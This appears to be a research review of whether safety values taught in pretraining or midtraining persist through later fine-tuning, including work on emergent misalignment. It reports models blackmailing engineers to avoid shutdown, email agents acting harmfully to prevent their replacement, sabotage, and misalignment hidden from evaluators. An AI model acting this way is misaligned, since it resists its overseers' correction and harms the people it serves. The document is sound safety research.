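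Pretraining may not be the only way to make safety last. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared SafeLM-1.7B, a released model whose pretraining had included safety data, with its ordinary counterpart, SmolLM2-1.7B. After the same post-training and fine-tuning on GSM8K, SafeLM kept most of its safety, while SmolLM2 became much more willing to answer harmful requests. The researchers then tried to transfer SafeLM's safety to SmolLM2 without repeating pretraining.

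In the method, called on-policy distillation, SmolLM2 writes an answer to a safety prompt, SafeLM assigns probabilities to the possible tokens at each position, and training moves SmolLM2's probabilities towards SafeLM's. With this step added before the usual safety post-training, the GSM8K fine-tuning run raised the rate of successful attacks by 5.00 percentage points, compared with 11.58 for safety post-training alone. A model can therefore acquire fairly durable safety after ordinary pretraining, though in this case it learned from a model that had acquired its safety earlier. The distilled SmolLM2 also avoided much of the loss of ability, averaging 48.20% on three general tests, compared with 27.42% for SafeLM.

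The further training used harmless data (GSM8K), so these results don't show that early safety data would protect a model from harmful narrow fine-tuning.

### Never learning something and learning to withhold it

The strongest evidence on deliberately harmful later training concerns knowledge that developers left out of pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the pretraining data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They tested the models with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Their strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. They found no loss of unrelated abilities.

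They compared filtering with safeguards added after pretraining, mainly circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its internal processing of a chosen subject. Before any tampering, the two approaches suppressed the unwanted knowledge about equally well. They then fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added later could withstand. By comparison, Schreiber and Goldstein's repeat of the insecure-code experiment took 43 steps.

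When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the threat questions didn't change. A model trained to withhold knowledge still has it in its weights, so later training only has to weaken whatever holds it back, and text with no dangerous content can do that by accident. If a model never learned the facts, later training has to supply them.

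The barrier is largely the difficulty of getting good training data. O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps of fine-tuning a large amount in absolute terms. They point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost, but that collecting good training material on a dangerous subject may be expensive and require experts.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a similar advantage using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after pretraining. At 1.8 billion parameters, the unlearned model was initially much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, but it recovered faster. A model trained with individual medical words removed needed 13 times as many tokens as the unlearned model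 to match an unfiltered one. A model trained with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many. As in the music experiments, performance before the later run poorly predicted retention.

How durable filtering looks also depends on the measure. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the pretraining data of a model with 1 billion parameters, then fine-tuned it on medical papers. The model matched an unfiltered model's loss on such papers after 0.10 million tokens, about 1/3,000 of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models, subjects, filters and measures all differ. A model can probably lower its loss on medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, well before it can answer questions about the facts.

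In addition to filtering, Glarou and Jaggi then added a training step at regular intervals during pretraining that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. This raised the fine-tuning needed from 0.10 million to 2.09 million tokens. In smaller models, they also varied when these suppression steps began but kept the number of steps fixed. The table shows how much fine-tuning each model needed, as a multiple of the amount needed after filtering alone.

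| Model size | Suppression from the start | From 20% | From 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 3.05 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| 224 million parameters | 4.07 | 6.11 | 6.78 |
| 521 million parameters | 13.53 | – | 16.01 |

Starting at 60% gave the most resistance at every size, which counts against the rule that earlier is always better. Suppression during pretraining still beat unlearning afterwards, which took only about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much fine-tuning to overcome as filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model may first need to develop separate representations of medicine and neighbouring subjects, because otherwise suppressing one disrupts the others.

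Filtering pretraining data also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on questions when the prompt included the relevant passage. Circuit breaking made this harder, so the two methods complement each other, though no defence in the study withstood every attack.

### Why filtering does less for values

Filtering works for facts that appear in a small share of documents and that a model can't easily infer from the rest, but it works less reliably for values. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities, such as producing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise facts. They retested models that another group had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. In the experiments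 by Sam and colleagues, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe under top-*k* decoding. One explanation is that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

Filtering a subject out of pretraining data can make it easier to teach a model to refuse questions on that subject. Rathi and Radford trained their medical models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with medical words removed refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without a notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. They think it only had to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. That wouldn't work for toxic or manipulative text, which mostly uses ordinary words. The refusal training also failed when they removed whole documents, since that model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

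The abilities involved in emergent misalignment are harder to filter out. A model that can write secure code already has most of the knowledge it needs to write insecure code, and a model that knows sound medical advice can learn to give the opposite, so a developer couldn't remove the harmful ability without also removing the useful one. Developers could instead teach good values during pretraining, but those values would have to survive later training that contradicts them.

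*Alignment Pretraining* tested this view by giving the same post-training to four models with different pretraining data. The post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 4 billion tokens, then preference training on 270,000 pairs of answers. The models whose pretraining included positive descriptions of AI behaviour remained better aligned than the baselines. However, fine-tuning on a small harmful dataset still misaligned all four, so values that last through ordinary post-training can still be lost.

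## Teaching values between pretraining and post-training

Developers who teach values from the start of pretraining must repeat the full run whenever they change the data. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* have only 6.9 billion parameters, yet each took about 20,000 GPU hours to train. Midtraining takes less compute because developers can train an existing base model on documents about how an AI should behave, just before it learns to act as an assistant.

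If the base model learns from these documents as it did from the rest of its pretraining text, the values in them might persist through both post-training and later training on harmful data. There is better evidence that they persist through post-training than through harmful training.

### How synthetic document training works

In synthetic document training, a language model writes documents that look like ordinary text from the web or an archive. The base model then trains on them as in pretraining. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, give an unusually detailed account of the process. Their main experiment uses an invented shipping world in which AI clerks assign trading runs to crews, following a charter that shares out the work fairly. They produced the training data in five steps:

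1. They wrote a short specification of the charter and divided it into parts, such as a single rule for breaking ties.
2. They paired each part with a type of document and a setting, using a grid of 68 types and 36 settings. One document might be an incident report and another a textbook chapter.
3. A language model wrote each document as if the charter were an established fact, then criticised its own draft and rewrote it.
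4. A model acting as judge rejected documents that got the rule wrong, missed their assigned part or read unnaturally. Together with automatic checks, this removed about a fifth of the documents in the main batches.
5. They mixed the remaining documents with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text and trained the base model on the mixture.

The model then went through general instruction training so that it could hold a conversation.

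A developer could put the same content into conversations instead of documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared the two formats at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They used material about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. Models trained on documents recalled the constitution better than models trained on the same content as questions and answers, although the gap was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers think pretraining gets a model used to learning facts from documents, whereas chat data may also teach it that the assistant makes things up.

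### Falling back on pretrained expectations

The case for this kind of training depends on the hypothesis that safety training leaves gaps. Anthropic had found that Claude 4 and other companies' models sometimes used blackmail in fictional tests where engineers were about to shut them down. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training might have generalised badly, or safety training might not have covered these situations, so Claude acted on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining.

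They now think the third explanation is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, but in the blackmail test the model acted on its own with access to software tools. They suggest that in such an unfamiliar situation the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and pretraining text contains many stories in which an AI turns against people.

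Unlike elasticity, this hypothesis applies even without further training. A model can fall back on pretrained expectations in situations that its safety training didn't cover. Changing those expectations should therefore help most where safety training covers little.

Kutasov and colleagues first tested the hypothesis by changing the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude. That fits the hypothesis, since safety training had shaped a character called Claude. But the model might have been playing a character it didn't treat as itself, and the test can't show that the bad behaviour came from pretraining.

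In a better test, the researchers changed the expectations by training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that act in line with the constitution, then giving it a small amount of generic chat training. This model misbehaved less than a copy trained without the stories, even though the stories were not about blackmail or similar dilemmas. With a larger set of constitutional documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

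### How late the documents can come

*Alignment Pretraining* tested the same idea by varying how much text about AI a model saw. The researchers described high-stakes situations and asked each model to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one. A base model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced it to 9%. The rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on questions from a textbook that the researchers had not used to generate the documents.

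They then varied the timing. One model trained on the positive documents throughout pretraining and midtraining, for about 5.5 billion tokens. Two others trained on about 500 million tokens of them, one during the last 9% of base-model training and the other during the final 1%. After identical post-training, the model that trained on them throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that trained on them in the final 1%. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit with about a tenth of the documents, added at the end.

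The late documents had a larger effect on the base models, but the model with documents throughout did slightly better after post-training. The early-exposure view predicts this pattern, but a two-percentage-point gap between single training runs is weak evidence, and the model with documents throughout was also trained on far more of them.

Post-training can also reverse an effect of earlier training. A base model trained on documents about misaligned AIs chose the misaligned action 51% of the time, compared with 45% for the ordinary base model. After post-training, it behaved better than the ordinary model. This may be because post-training can more easily suppress a behaviour that the model already represents clearly.

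### How documents change what fine-tuning teaches

Midtraining may also work by changing what a model learns from the next stage. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with a deliberately trivial example. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on different documents about the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One set of documents attributed the preferences to a belief that good things should be affordable, and the other to a fondness for American culture.

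Both copies then received the same fine-tuning on conversations that expressed the cheese preferences. The first favoured cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The fine-tuning data was consistent with either value, and the earlier documents determined which one the model generalised to.

Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment on six models and found a less consistent effect. They pointed out that documents praising affordability could make a model favour cheap things without any help from the fine-tuning. To isolate the combined effect, they calculated

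[*T*(both) − *T*(fine-tuning only)] − [*T*(documents only) − *T*(neither)]

where *T* is the strength of the value after each kind of training. Suppose a model favours the cheaper option 70% of the time after both, 50% after the cheese fine-tuning alone, 55% after the documents alone and 45% after neither. The documents add 20 points with the fine-tuning and 10 without it, so the combined effect is 10 points.

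Across six models and two values, the combined effect was clearly positive in six of twelve cases and marginal in a seventh. It appeared in Llama for the pro-American value but not for affordability, and the reverse was true in Mistral-Nemo. The replication casts doubt on how general the effect is but does not rule it out, because these were single training runs and some of the original data were unavailable.

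Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. They wrote a specification explaining why an AI shouldn't put its survival or goals above acting ethically, and trained two Qwen models on 41 million tokens of documents about it. They then fine-tuned the models on simple conversations that followed the specification. In the test, each model worked as a company's email agent, discovered it might be replaced, and had a chance to do something harmful to prevent this.

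| Training | Harmful action, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful action, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before midtraining or alignment fine-tuning | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Midtraining helped at every amount of fine-tuning data tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. On Qwen3-32B, though, fine-tuning alone nearly matched midtraining when the data included written reasoning and there were enough examples. In that case, midtraining mainly reduced the amount of later data the model needed to reach the same behaviour.

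Models seem to behave better when they are given explanations as well as rules. When Li and colleagues used a specification containing only rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases, compared with 2% when the specification also explained the rules. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar effect in ordinary fine-tuning. Examples in which an assistant only avoided an unethical action cut the misbehaviour rate from 22% to 15%, while examples in which it also reasoned about ethics cut the rate to about 3%.

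### Later training that doesn't oppose the values

To test whether such gains last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One received only generic fine-tuning. They first trained the other three on constitutional documents, then fine-tuned two of these for harmlessness or for answering questions about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning, and the advantage from the earlier training persisted.

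The reinforcement learning used tasks intended to make the model more harmless, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. The researchers don't claim that the documents would stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating.

*Alignment Pretraining* includes a more neutral test. After post-training, the researchers fine-tuned their models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming conversations. The models largely kept their post-training level of alignment and did not return to their base-model levels, which is evidence against a strong form of elasticity. But gains from post-training were as durable as gains from pretraining, so the test doesn't show that the documents made values especially durable.

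OpenAI used the same kind of documents and got weaker results. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), its researchers took a model similar to the company's reasoning model o4-mini and trained separate copies on 340 million tokens about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. A third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

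On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copies still differed in the expected order, but by less than in the original study. On most tests with realistic conversations, the copy trained on documents about bad AIs did about as well as the one trained on documents about good AIs. When tested as agents, the three copies had similar average scores. OpenAI concluded that further reinforcement learning mattered more than the midtraining. Some of the midtraining's effect may have faded, and some may never have extended to situations so unlike the documents.

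The clearest loss of a taught value under ordinary training comes from a study of compassion for animals, which standard safety training rarely addresses. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 documents linking AI assistants with concern for animals, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. The study then trained both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. The table gives their scores on a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare.

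| Ordinary examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage fell from 36 percentage points to 6, and then to a statistically insignificant difference. Both compassion scores rose in that last step, so the smaller gap didn't reflect a further loss of compassion. The researchers suspect that the ordinary data helped the copy trained on answers because it was structured differently from those compassionate answers. The copy trained on documents also learned from more relevant text, 5.12 million tokens compared with 0.19 million for the answers.

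Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their result differs from *Alignment Pretraining* because they added documents to a model that already had instruction training. Another of their experiments counts against this explanation, because it started from a base model and ordinary supervised fine-tuning still greatly reduced compassion scores, though reinforcement learning did not. The amount of data may also explain the difference, since even the late versions in *Alignment Pretraining* trained on about a hundred times as many tokens of relevant documents. Ordinary later training can therefore weaken a lightly taught value even when nothing in the new data opposes it.

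### Later data that contradicts the values

Baines and colleagues designed their fictional shipping world, Dispatch, to test what happens when later data opposes the documents. The model can follow one of two motives: the Charter, which means picking the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year, with further rules for ties, or Coin, which means picking the cheapest crew. The fictional setting limits what a model could already know about it, although a general preference for profit may still come from pretraining.

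The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents about the Charter. After general instruction training, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice. They then tested it on cases in which the motives conflicted. In a second version of the fine-tuning, they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the clerk violated the Charter by picking the cheapest crew.

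| Midtraining | Followed the Charter after ambiguous examples | Followed the Charter after 2% favoured profit |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text only | 37% | 5% |
| 190 million tokens of Charter training | 90% | 13% |
| 1 billion tokens of Charter training | 89% | 17% |

A few conflicting examples undid almost all of the effect of midtraining, and five times as much midtraining made little difference. The same happened in smaller models. Gemma-3-27B followed the Charter 75% of the time after the ambiguous examples and 5% after the conflicting ones, compared with 10% for a copy trained without Charter documents.

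The conflicting data was stronger than its 2% share suggests. The other 8,028 examples fitted either motive, so every example that distinguished between the two favoured profit. The 164 conflicting examples were also enough to teach the profit motive by themselves, since they moved the model with no Charter documents from 37% to 5%.

Midtraining gave more protection when it taught profit instead of the Charter. GLM-4.5-Air trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after ambiguous fine-tuning, and 46% of the time after fine-tuning with 164 examples that favoured the Charter. Without the profit documents, the second figure was 9%. In the full results, the model trained on those documents still chose the cheapest crew more often than the Charter's choice (46% to 38%), although the paper's text describes its preference as reversed. It is unclear why profit lasted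 better, but pretraining may already have made it the easier motive to learn.

The conflicting examples changed the model's decisions much more than its statements about the Charter. When questioned, the model trained on the 164 profit examples described and endorsed the Charter about as well as the model trained without them. A developer who tested the model's values only by asking about them would have missed the damage.

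Some of the taught behaviour was weak even when the fine-tuning examples did not conflict with it. In one test, all the examples followed the Charter, but none depended on two of its seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy that was not trained on Charter documents. In another setting, the researchers taught models the rules of an invented programming language, then fine-tuned them on programs that used only half of the rules. Models of every size used the other half less as fine-tuning went on.

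The Dispatch results come from a few model families and a simple task, mostly with one training run per condition. The researchers also acknowledge that AI companies may have better midtraining methods than the public ones they used. Picking the cheapest crew also isn't harmful in the way insecure code or dangerous medical advice is.

Their reproduction of Li and colleagues' work is closer to real safety training. They replaced some of the fine-tuning answers with ones that violated the specification, then measured how often Qwen2.5-32B took a harmful action while acting as a company's agent. Replacing 2% of the answers raised the rate from 6% to 31% with midtraining and from 44% to 65% without it.

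Whether midtraining made the model less vulnerable depends on the measure. The midtrained model finished with a much lower rate, but that rate had risen by 25 percentage points, compared with 21 for the model without midtraining. On the proportional scale used by Domingues and colleagues, the midtrained model's rise was smaller, at 0.27 against 0.38. The model without midtraining had less room to get worse in practice, because its rate was already approaching the 67% measured before any of this training.

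In this experiment, 98% of the fine-tuning answers still supported the specification, whereas the corresponding 98% in Dispatch were neutral. That may be why midtraining retained more of its benefit here. But when 20% of the answers were bad, the midtrained model had also reached 67%. Qwen3-32B, by contrast, didn't return to its starting rate until 80% of the answers were bad.

Harmful narrow fine-tuning is a more extreme case, because all the answers contradict the values. It misaligned all four models in *Alignment Pretraining*, and no pretraining mixture did consistently better than the others. The harmful data consisted of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. After the financial fine-tuning, even the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. The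 test didn't include the versions that saw these documents only near the end of training, but there is little reason to expect them to do better, because a version that saw about eleven times as many of the documents still failed.

Whether the later data contradicts the values therefore seems to matter more than the amount of data. In one study, hundreds of millions of tokens about programming and multiple-choice questions left alignment roughly unchanged, while in another, 164 contradictory examples reversed a model's choices. The comparison is only suggestive because the studies use different models and values. The animal-compassion result is also an exception to this pattern.

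Midtraining can still reduce the harm from contradictory data if it changes how the model generalises from that data. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) builds on inoculation prompting, which gives bad behaviour an explicit context during fine-tuning so that the model is less likely to adopt it elsewhere. The new method prepares the model during midtraining instead. After fine-tuning on risky advice, one midtrained model gave misaligned answers 21% of the time on the subject of the advice and 17% on other subjects, compared with 49% and 41% without the method.

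This is direct evidence that midtraining can make a model less vulnerable to harmful narrow data, although substantial misalignment remained. Inoculation prompting worked better on the subject of the advice and about equally well on other subjects. Baines and colleagues note that midtraining is sensitive to training settings and to cues in the prompt. A low average rate of misalignment may therefore hide bad behaviour that the right cue would bring out, as Dubiński and colleagues found with models that passed the standard misalignment questions.

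## The view that an earlier-trained character decides how narrow data generalises

In the cheese experiment, the same fine-tuning data taught two models different values because each had already trained on a different explanation of the preferences. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a broader account of how earlier training shapes what a model learns from later examples. It argues that a model must imitate the people, fictional characters and machines that appear in text to predict it, so it learns many characters during pretraining. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which becomes the default speaker in conversations with users.

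On this view, every fine-tuning example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Marks and colleagues predict that training on a prompt *x* and an answer *y* makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would reply to *x* with *y*. A programmer who hides a security hole in someone else's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so training on insecure code should make the Assistant more malicious on every subject. The same code is weaker evidence of malice if the user asked for it, which would explain why educational requests and inoculation prompting reduce the effect. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* that narrow harmful data shifts a hidden variable governing behaviour across tasks, and that the effect is not simply individual errors spreading.

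Post-training also determines how strongly the model favours the Assistant over a malicious character before harmful fine-tuning begins. If the examples were independent pieces of evidence, the odds of a malicious speaker after *n* examples would be

odds after = odds before × *R*ⁿ

where *R* is how many times likelier a malicious speaker is than a careful one to give such an answer. With starting odds of 1 to 1,000 and *R* = 3, a malicious speaker becomes the likelier explanation after seven examples. With odds of 1 to a million, it takes 13. With 6,000 insecure-code examples, even a very strong default character should only delay the change. Gradient training doesn't follow this rule exactly, and thousands of similar examples aren't independent evidence. But the calculation suggests that earlier training would protect a model better by lowering *R*, so that harmful examples imply less about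 the speaker, than by strengthening the default.

Some of the evidence comes from inside models. Wang and colleagues identified the internal feature that most strongly controls emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, and Marks and colleagues point out that this feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Marks and colleagues also cite Lu and colleagues' finding that a direction in models' activations tracks how assistant-like their behaviour is, and that the same direction exists in the base models. They are still unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains.

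### Why a general solution is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could, in principle, learn to give bad advice only about medicine. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, showed that such a narrow solution exists. Ordinary fine-tuning led to general misalignment, but the model learned the narrow behaviour when they added a KL divergence penalty to limit how far its other behaviour could change. The general solution reached a lower loss, withstood perturbations better and had more influence on the model's predictions of pretraining text than the narrow one.

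A toy calculation shows why the general solution can require a smaller change to the model. Suppose a model's tendency to give harmful answers depends on two features, each of strength 1. One represents a harmful speaker on any subject, and the other is active only for medical questions. Fine-tuning has to raise the tendency by 4 on medical questions by adding weight to one or both features. The smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, adds a weight of 2 to each feature and has a length of about 2.8, but it also raises the tendency by 2 on every other subject. A purely medical solution adds a weight of 4 to the medical feature alone, which is a change of length 4.

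If pretraining has made the general feature three times as strong, the smallest sufficient change has weights of 1.2 and 0.4, and 3.6 of the 4 units carry over to other subjects. Gradient descent finds the smallest change in a linear model like this one, so the spread to other subjects depends on how strongly earlier training made the model represent harmfulness in general. The general solution's greater influence on pretraining text could in this way connect a model's earlier training to its vulnerability to narrow fine-tuning.

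Robustness also matters because training is noisy and is more likely to settle on a solution that survives small disturbances. By the same reasoning, a model held at the narrow solution by a penalty should return to the general one once the penalty is removed, because that lowers the loss. A developer who used a penalty to contain the harm in one run might then see it spread in the next.

None of this proves that the general solution is a character. A model could have a general feature for harmful text without representing anyone who would write it.

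### A representation that exists before the harmful data

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for a representation of the speaker in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, with a system prompt that described the speaker first as dangerously reckless and then as cautious. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the model's activations came from the description. For each of four unrelated domains, Nadaf kept the four directions that best captured this difference. The domains' sets of directions overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would.

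Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing an equal number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is good causal evidence that harmful fine-tuning used something the model already had. However, removing the directions also eliminated the bad behaviour that the narrow data taught, so the intervention may have stopped the model from learning the harmful lesson at all. Nadaf also studied only one model, which had already been through post-training, so the experiment can't show which earlier stage created the representation.

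Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four domains caused more broad misalignment than the variety of the data alone could explain. The character view predicts this, because bad advice in four fields is stronger evidence that the speaker is reckless in general. But when Nadaf fine-tuned the model on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the same code with educational requests. If the speaker's apparent intent decides how the data generalise, the code without educational requests should have caused more misalignment.

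### Harm depends on the prompt

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that models fine-tuned on harmful data gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to that data. They collected 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and used each model's activations before harmful fine-tuning to measure each prompt's distance from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before. The harm should be much more uniform if fine-tuning replaced the Assistant with a malicious character, because the model would then misbehave on any prompt that gave it the chance.

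Li, Dai and colleagues then used a system prompt to instruct models to act evil. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.08 across four models, compared with −0.75 for the same models after harmful fine-tuning. They conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a switch to a general evil persona.

This evidence is stronger against a complete switch than against any role for character. The average correlation for evil prompts masks a range from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. A system prompt also applies to the whole conversation, whereas fine-tuning may teach a model to adopt a character mainly in situations like those in the data. The −0.73 figure uses each model's best-performing layer and scores averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts, so distance probably predicts individual answers less well. In three of the four datasets (all but insecure code), nearby prompts were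 also more open-ended, which leaves more room for harm.

The format of the data also matters. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. They also tested Soligo and colleagues' claim that different harmful datasets lead to the same internal representation of misalignment. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction cut misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction learned from insecure code raised them to 15.28%. If the two datasets had produced the same representation, removing either direction should have reduced misaligned answers, so there may be several representations, each suited to a different kind of data.

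Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found a similar dependence on context. They fine-tuned models on harmful data from three subjects and four tasks, such as giving advice and writing summaries. Misalignment spread more readily to a new subject with the same task than to a new task on the same subject. A model's character may therefore influence its answers most in tasks that allow that character to show.

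### Giving a model a character first

The most direct test of this view is *Context Awareness*, a 2026 forum post in which researchers applied harmful narrow fine-tuning to eleven versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each already trained to have a different character. The characters ranged from loving and humorous to sarcastic and misaligned. Each was based on a written constitution of traits, paired with questions about varied situations. Each version had first gone through preference training on answers that fitted its traits, then supervised fine-tuning on text in which it reflected on its own behaviour.

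The researchers fine-tuned every version, and an ordinary instruct model as the baseline, separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. From each fine-tuned model, they sampled 50 answers to each of the eight questions in the original emergent misalignment experiment, for a total of 1,200 answers per character across the three datasets. GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted scores of 30 or less as severe misalignment. They also wrote four constitutions of their own, intended to help a model distinguish a training example from a statement of its values, but sampled only about 240 answers for each.

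| Character trained beforehand | Answers | Severely misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 1,200 | 7.0% |
| Misaligned | 1,200 | 6.0% |
| Sarcastic | 1,200 | 5.3% |
| Sycophantic | 1,200 | 4.8% |
| Humorous | 1,200 | 4.4% |
| Purpose-built, context skills only | about 240 | 7.9% |
| Purpose-built, context skills and good character | about 240 | 3.8% |

All eleven original characters had lower rates than the baseline, but the differences are small. With 1,200 independent answers, a rate of 7.0% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. The humorous model's rate was 2.6 points below the baseline, which is nearly three times the standard error of the difference, while the misaligned model's was 1.0 point below, or about one standard error. The rate for the best purpose-built constitution is based on roughly nine severe answers and has a standard error of 1.2 points, so the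 test can't distinguish it from the humorous character's rate.

The true uncertainty is larger, because the answers come from only eight questions and the researchers trained one model for each character and dataset. All eleven comparisons also share one baseline, so if that baseline were unusually bad by chance, every character would look protective.

The misaligned character's low rate is particularly hard to interpret. The researchers treat it as evidence against the idea that a malicious character makes a model easier to misalign. But this character's constitution describes taking quiet pleasure in causing harm and concealing it, and the model still scored 98.1 out of 100 for alignment on a sample of 80 answers before any harmful fine-tuning. The test evidently couldn't detect the character, so it could also have missed covert harm after the fine-tuning.

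The post's measurements of internal activations are weak evidence as well. During harmful fine-tuning, the model with a "goodness" character moved less along a misalignment direction than the baseline did, but the researchers should expect this because they defined that direction by the baseline's movement. The post also gives inconsistent figures for the financial data. In one experiment, the baseline's score settled near 50 and the goodness model's at 85 to 90, but elsewhere the post reports a gap of only 4 to 9 points between the character-trained models and the baseline on this dataset.

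The differences between characters were much larger on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The good and loving models each gave no severely misaligned answers out of 1,200, while 17.2% of the sarcastic model's answers were severely misaligned. The sarcastic model's average alignment score was 65.9, compared with 85.0 for the Llama baseline.

A commenter on the post suggested that sarcasm training may have given Llama a ready explanation for the harmful data, which fits the character view. Wang and colleagues had found that obviously bad advice strengthens internal features related to sarcasm, presumably because a sarcastic speaker might plausibly give such advice. The researchers reported that Llama's worst answers were full of stereotyped sneering, while Qwen's were often not sarcastic at all. It isn't clear why the two models differed. Some of Llama's 17.2% may also reflect the sarcastic character itself,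 if the judge would have marked its jokes as misaligned before the harmful fine-tuning.

### Character or extra training

Several commenters pointed out that any extra fine-tuning might make a model harder to change, whatever character it teaches. One said the study's biggest gap was the lack of a control model given the same amount of fine-tuning on varied, neutral data before the harmful run. The researchers agreed and said they were considering such a control, along with a neutral constitution containing traits such as "I respond to questions when asked".

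Comparing the characters with one another partly fills the gap, because they all went through the same kind of training. On Qwen, all eleven had average alignment scores between 84.6 and 85.8, compared with 80.0 for the baseline. Loving and malicious characters should have scored further apart if the content of the character mattered much, so extra training is the simpler explanation for Qwen. It can't explain the results on Llama, where the same procedure produced rates from zero to 17.2% depending on the character.

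Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, ran a better-controlled experiment at OpenAI, though they put pressure on the model with a prompt rather than fine-tuning. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. A comparison model was trained on the usual data alone. A system prompt calling for bad medical guidance lowered the comparison model's average score on five health and mental-health tests by 0.251, on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered the score of the model trained on beneficial traits by 0.119. A prompt calling for careful guidance improved both models about equally. Both models had the same amount of reinforcement learning, so extra training can't explain these results.

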